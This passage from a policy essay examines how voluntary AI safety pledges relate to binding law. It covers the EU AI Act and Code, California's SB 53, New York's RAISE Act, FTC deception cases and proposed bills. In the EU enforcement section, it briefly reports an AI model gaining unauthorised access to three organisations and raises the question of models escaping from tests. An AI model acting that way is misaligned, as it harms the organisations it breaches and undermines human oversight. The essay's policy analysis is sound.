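Government pressure might also make voluntary promises work better. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under a federal policy, plants that found, reported and fixed their own violations could get lower penalties. Short and Toffel examined which of the plants that committed to policing themselves later complied better with the law.

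Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor history of compliance were also significantly less likely to follow through.

The last result gives little reason to expect a pledge to reform a laggard, since the plants most in need of improvement were the least likely to keep their promises. The study wasn't an experiment, so plants under heavy surveillance may have differed in other ways. A promise about known air-pollution rules is also easier to keep than one about poorly understood AI risks. Still, the study suggests that a government gains more by inspecting companies regularly than by threatening them into signing. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

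### The European code and the law behind it

Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, as they would with a joint pledge, but the duties come from the EU's AI Act, which binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means.

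The Act requires all such companies to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Companies with the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

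Under this second set of duties, described in the Code's safety chapter, a company writes a framework with tiers of risk, at least one of which no current model has reached, and estimates when its models might pass the highest tier. The company must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Zhang and colleagues add that it has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

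The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Nvidia isn't on the Commission's list. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that have not signed.

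So Meta and Nvidia, a third of the White House accord's signatories, are outside the Code altogether. This matters less than it would for an ordinary pledge, because companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act. Those that do sign can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Mistral, which signed the Code, had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments. If one of its models carries systemic risk, it must now give the EU's AI Office a framework, though the public may never see the full document.

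The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models already on the market when the duties began. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models to test them, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market (高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Europe has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but not these powers over models.

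The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that requests had covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office wanted to know about the break-in at Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

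That is an advance on the accord, under which nobody outside a company can demand a document. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. Its duties apply to models on the European market, and a model that escapes from a test may not be on any market yet. If the Act doesn't apply to models before release, it won't cover some of the accidents that worry the companies most.

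The Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Short and Toffel found that voluntary promises worked best under heavy surveillance, which suggests that this shortage could weaken the AI companies' promises too.

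### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model passes a threshold.

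The company must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance with its own framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects whistleblowers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

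Under SB 53, a large American company that ignores its own safety framework may be breaking the law, whereas under the Seoul text it had to answer only to critics. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog that had followed the Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The dispute was over how to read the framework's wording, which OpenAI had called ambiguous. A prosecutor in such a case would have to show that the company's reading of its own framework was wrong.

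New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an order generally can't override them without an act of Congress.

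### Can a broken promise count as deception?

Consumer-protection law may apply to some pledges that no AI statute covers. Under US federal law, a company deceives its customers if it makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such a claim even if the company made it voluntarily.

The FTC has enforced promises made under a voluntary scheme before. Under Safe Harbor, American companies could promise to follow European privacy principles, and thousands did. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched a social network called Buzz, and of falsely claiming to follow the Safe Harbor principles. Google settled and accepted independent privacy audits for 20 years. The next year it paid $22.5 million because the FTC said it had violated the settlement.

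An AI company could face a similar case if it told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities and then released one untested. But the Google case also shows how slow this kind of enforcement is. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking the order that follows. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who use a chatbot have never heard of the Seoul commitments. Its case would be stronger if the customer were a business that chose the company for its safety record.

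States have their own deception laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of suppressing internal warnings and misleading users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The suit concerns OpenAI's public statements about its product rather than any joint pledge, but if it succeeds, companies will have to be more careful about what they claim in both product statements and joint pledges.

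Deception law punishes the gap between what a company says and what it does, so a laggard can protect itself by saying less. xAI's framework is worded so loosely that it is hard to break, which means a claim to be following it is unlikely to be false.

### Proposals in Washington and Sacramento

Several bills would go further, but none of those described here was law in early December 2026. The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced with bipartisan support on 23 July. It replaced the frontier-AI part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Its requirements, which increase with the developer's size, include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

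According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, a developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a developer in an emergency that threatened imminent catastrophe. A federal watchdog would report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry. These measures would address some of the gaps in the White House accord, which leaves each company to find its own auditor.

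The bill would also override some state laws to give companies a single set of rules. That could lower the minimum standard companies must meet if the federal rules were weaker than California's. Groups quoted by Capitol Releases thought the revised bill overrode less state law and had stronger audits than the earlier draft, though some wanted further changes. The bill went to two House committees. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

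California may move sooner. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the state published on 18 November. They would change California's law so that the state, rather than each company, sets minimum standards. Independent bodies would test models during training and development as well as after release. Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

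Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 7 December legislators introduced bills that overlap heavily with the recommendations, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). One of them, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

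### What enforcing a company's own framework achieves

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require each company to keep its own promises, but they don't make every company equally careful. The laws are hardest on companies that have made specific promises, which gives those companies a reason to make vaguer ones in the future.

SB 53 limits this a little. It lists the subjects that a framework must cover, and a company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company can cover every subject and still set a low standard. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed.

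Europe's law has a milder form of the same problem. The AI Office can reject a company's risk assessment, but *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that it still holds companies partly to their own criteria for what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public list of the criteria companies choose, so that outsiders can at least compare them. California's plan for state-set standards would address the problem more directly, if the state can write good standards.

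The penalties also look small compared with the possible gains. In the earlier example of a skipped safety test, only a penalty above $2 billion would deter the company.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | What it would take to reach 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 2,000 violations |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting about five and a half years |
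| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Annual turnover of about €67 billion |

A company that breaks a law risks more than a fine. A finding against it could frighten customers and help people who sue it for damages, and the EU can take a model off the market, which may worry a company more than any fine. Even a modest law also makes a company's published framework more reliable, because breaking the framework becomes illegal. Suspicious rivals can then trust it more, which should reduce the kind of mistrust that led the large groups to choose low effort in the minimum-effort game.

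### How a weak minimum can make things worse

A minimum standard can sometimes reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The developer first brings the system to a safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. The two share revenue that grows with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, their profits are

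developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each of them.

With r = 4, an even split of the revenue, and costs c₀ = c₁ = 1, the developer and the specialist each add one unit of safety without regulation, and the product ends at 2. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 1.8, the developer can add no safety, because it knows the specialist must bring the product up to 1.8 alone. The developer's profit then rises from 3 to 3.6, and the specialist goes ahead because it still makes a small profit. The product ends at 1.8, which is less safe than it was without the rule.

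| Minimum required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.4 from the specialist | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.8 from the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.2 from the specialist | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 from the developer, 1.8 from the specialist | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, the rule backfires when the minimum is between 1.5 and 2. The developer would lose too much revenue by exploiting a lower minimum, and a higher one forces the product above the level it would have reached without the rule. In the full model, the two companies first bargain over their shares, and Laufer and colleagues find that the effect still occurs in a wide range of settings.

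The last row shows the proposed remedy of regulating both companies. The developer can no longer leave the work to the specialist. In this example, the companies' combined profit also rises from 6 to 6.36, so both could gain from the rule if they split the profit suitably.

This model describes a supply chain, not rival developers, and assumes that safer products earn more. It doesn't show that a weak rule for all AI companies would make the careful ones less careful, though that might happen for other reasons, such as a common certificate hiding who did more. Its clearest lesson is that a law regulating only hospitals and banks that use AI could let the developers do less. SB 53 and Europe's rules for general-purpose models avoid that mistake by putting duties on the developers themselves.

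### Developers the law can't easily reach

A statute binds companies that refuse to sign a pledge, but only those within the government's jurisdiction. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, so Meta and DeepSeek have the same duties there as Mistral. A company can avoid these rules by staying out of the European market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its image-reading models from the EU. An attack planned elsewhere with such a model could still harm people in Europe.

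SB 53's revenue threshold creates another gap. A developer with a very capable model but little revenue is exempt from the main duties, although its model may be as useful to an attacker as a large company's. The threshold spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is the wrong basis for an exemption when overall safety depends on the least safe developer.

Rules are even harder to enforce on downloadable models because nobody can recall the copies. A fine or an order to remove the weights comes too late, so any check on a dangerous open model has to happen before its release. Europe's rules cover open models with systemic risk, but a developer with no staff or assets in Europe may not fear a European fine.

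China's developers answer mainly to the Chinese government. Five more Chinese companies joined the country's voluntary safety commitments in July 2025, when a revised text called for stronger assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to go further by requiring frameworks like those in California and Europe. If that happened, the three largest markets would require similar documents, though not the same level of safety. In September 2026, as Stan notes, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, but the call is not binding.

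American companies may also challenge these laws in court. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it forces them to speak and takes their trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the case is worth watching because of the constitutional arguments it previews. If those arguments succeed, laws that make companies publish safety information could also be vulnerable.

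### The case for staying voluntary

Opponents of binding rules have some good arguments. Nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks, and while a voluntary framework can change in a week, a law is hard to correct once companies and officials have organised their work around it. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. If it had written a detailed test for dangerous models in 2023, companies might now spend their time passing a test that no longer measured anything important.

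Voluntary promises also gave legislators a model. The frameworks that SB 53 makes compulsory began as company policies, and the Seoul commitments spread them to more companies before any law required them. Strict rules might have discouraged these early experiments, since a company writes down fewer commitments when it knows a court will enforce each one. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats is consistent with this.

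Government rules can also harm competition. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a company in a country with strict rules may lose ground to one in a country without them. Rules that drove development to the least regulated country would make a weakest-link risk worse.

These arguments are stronger against detailed or rigid rules than against any legal backing. A government can require honest incident reports and give inspectors access without deciding how every test should work, and it can update a technical standard without passing a new statute. Not all the leading companies want safety commitments to stay voluntary. OpenAI supported four of California's AI bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. A company that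 already pays for safety has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too. There is least reason to expect voluntary compliance from the plants with the worst records in Short and Toffel's study, and probably from the AI companies that resemble them.
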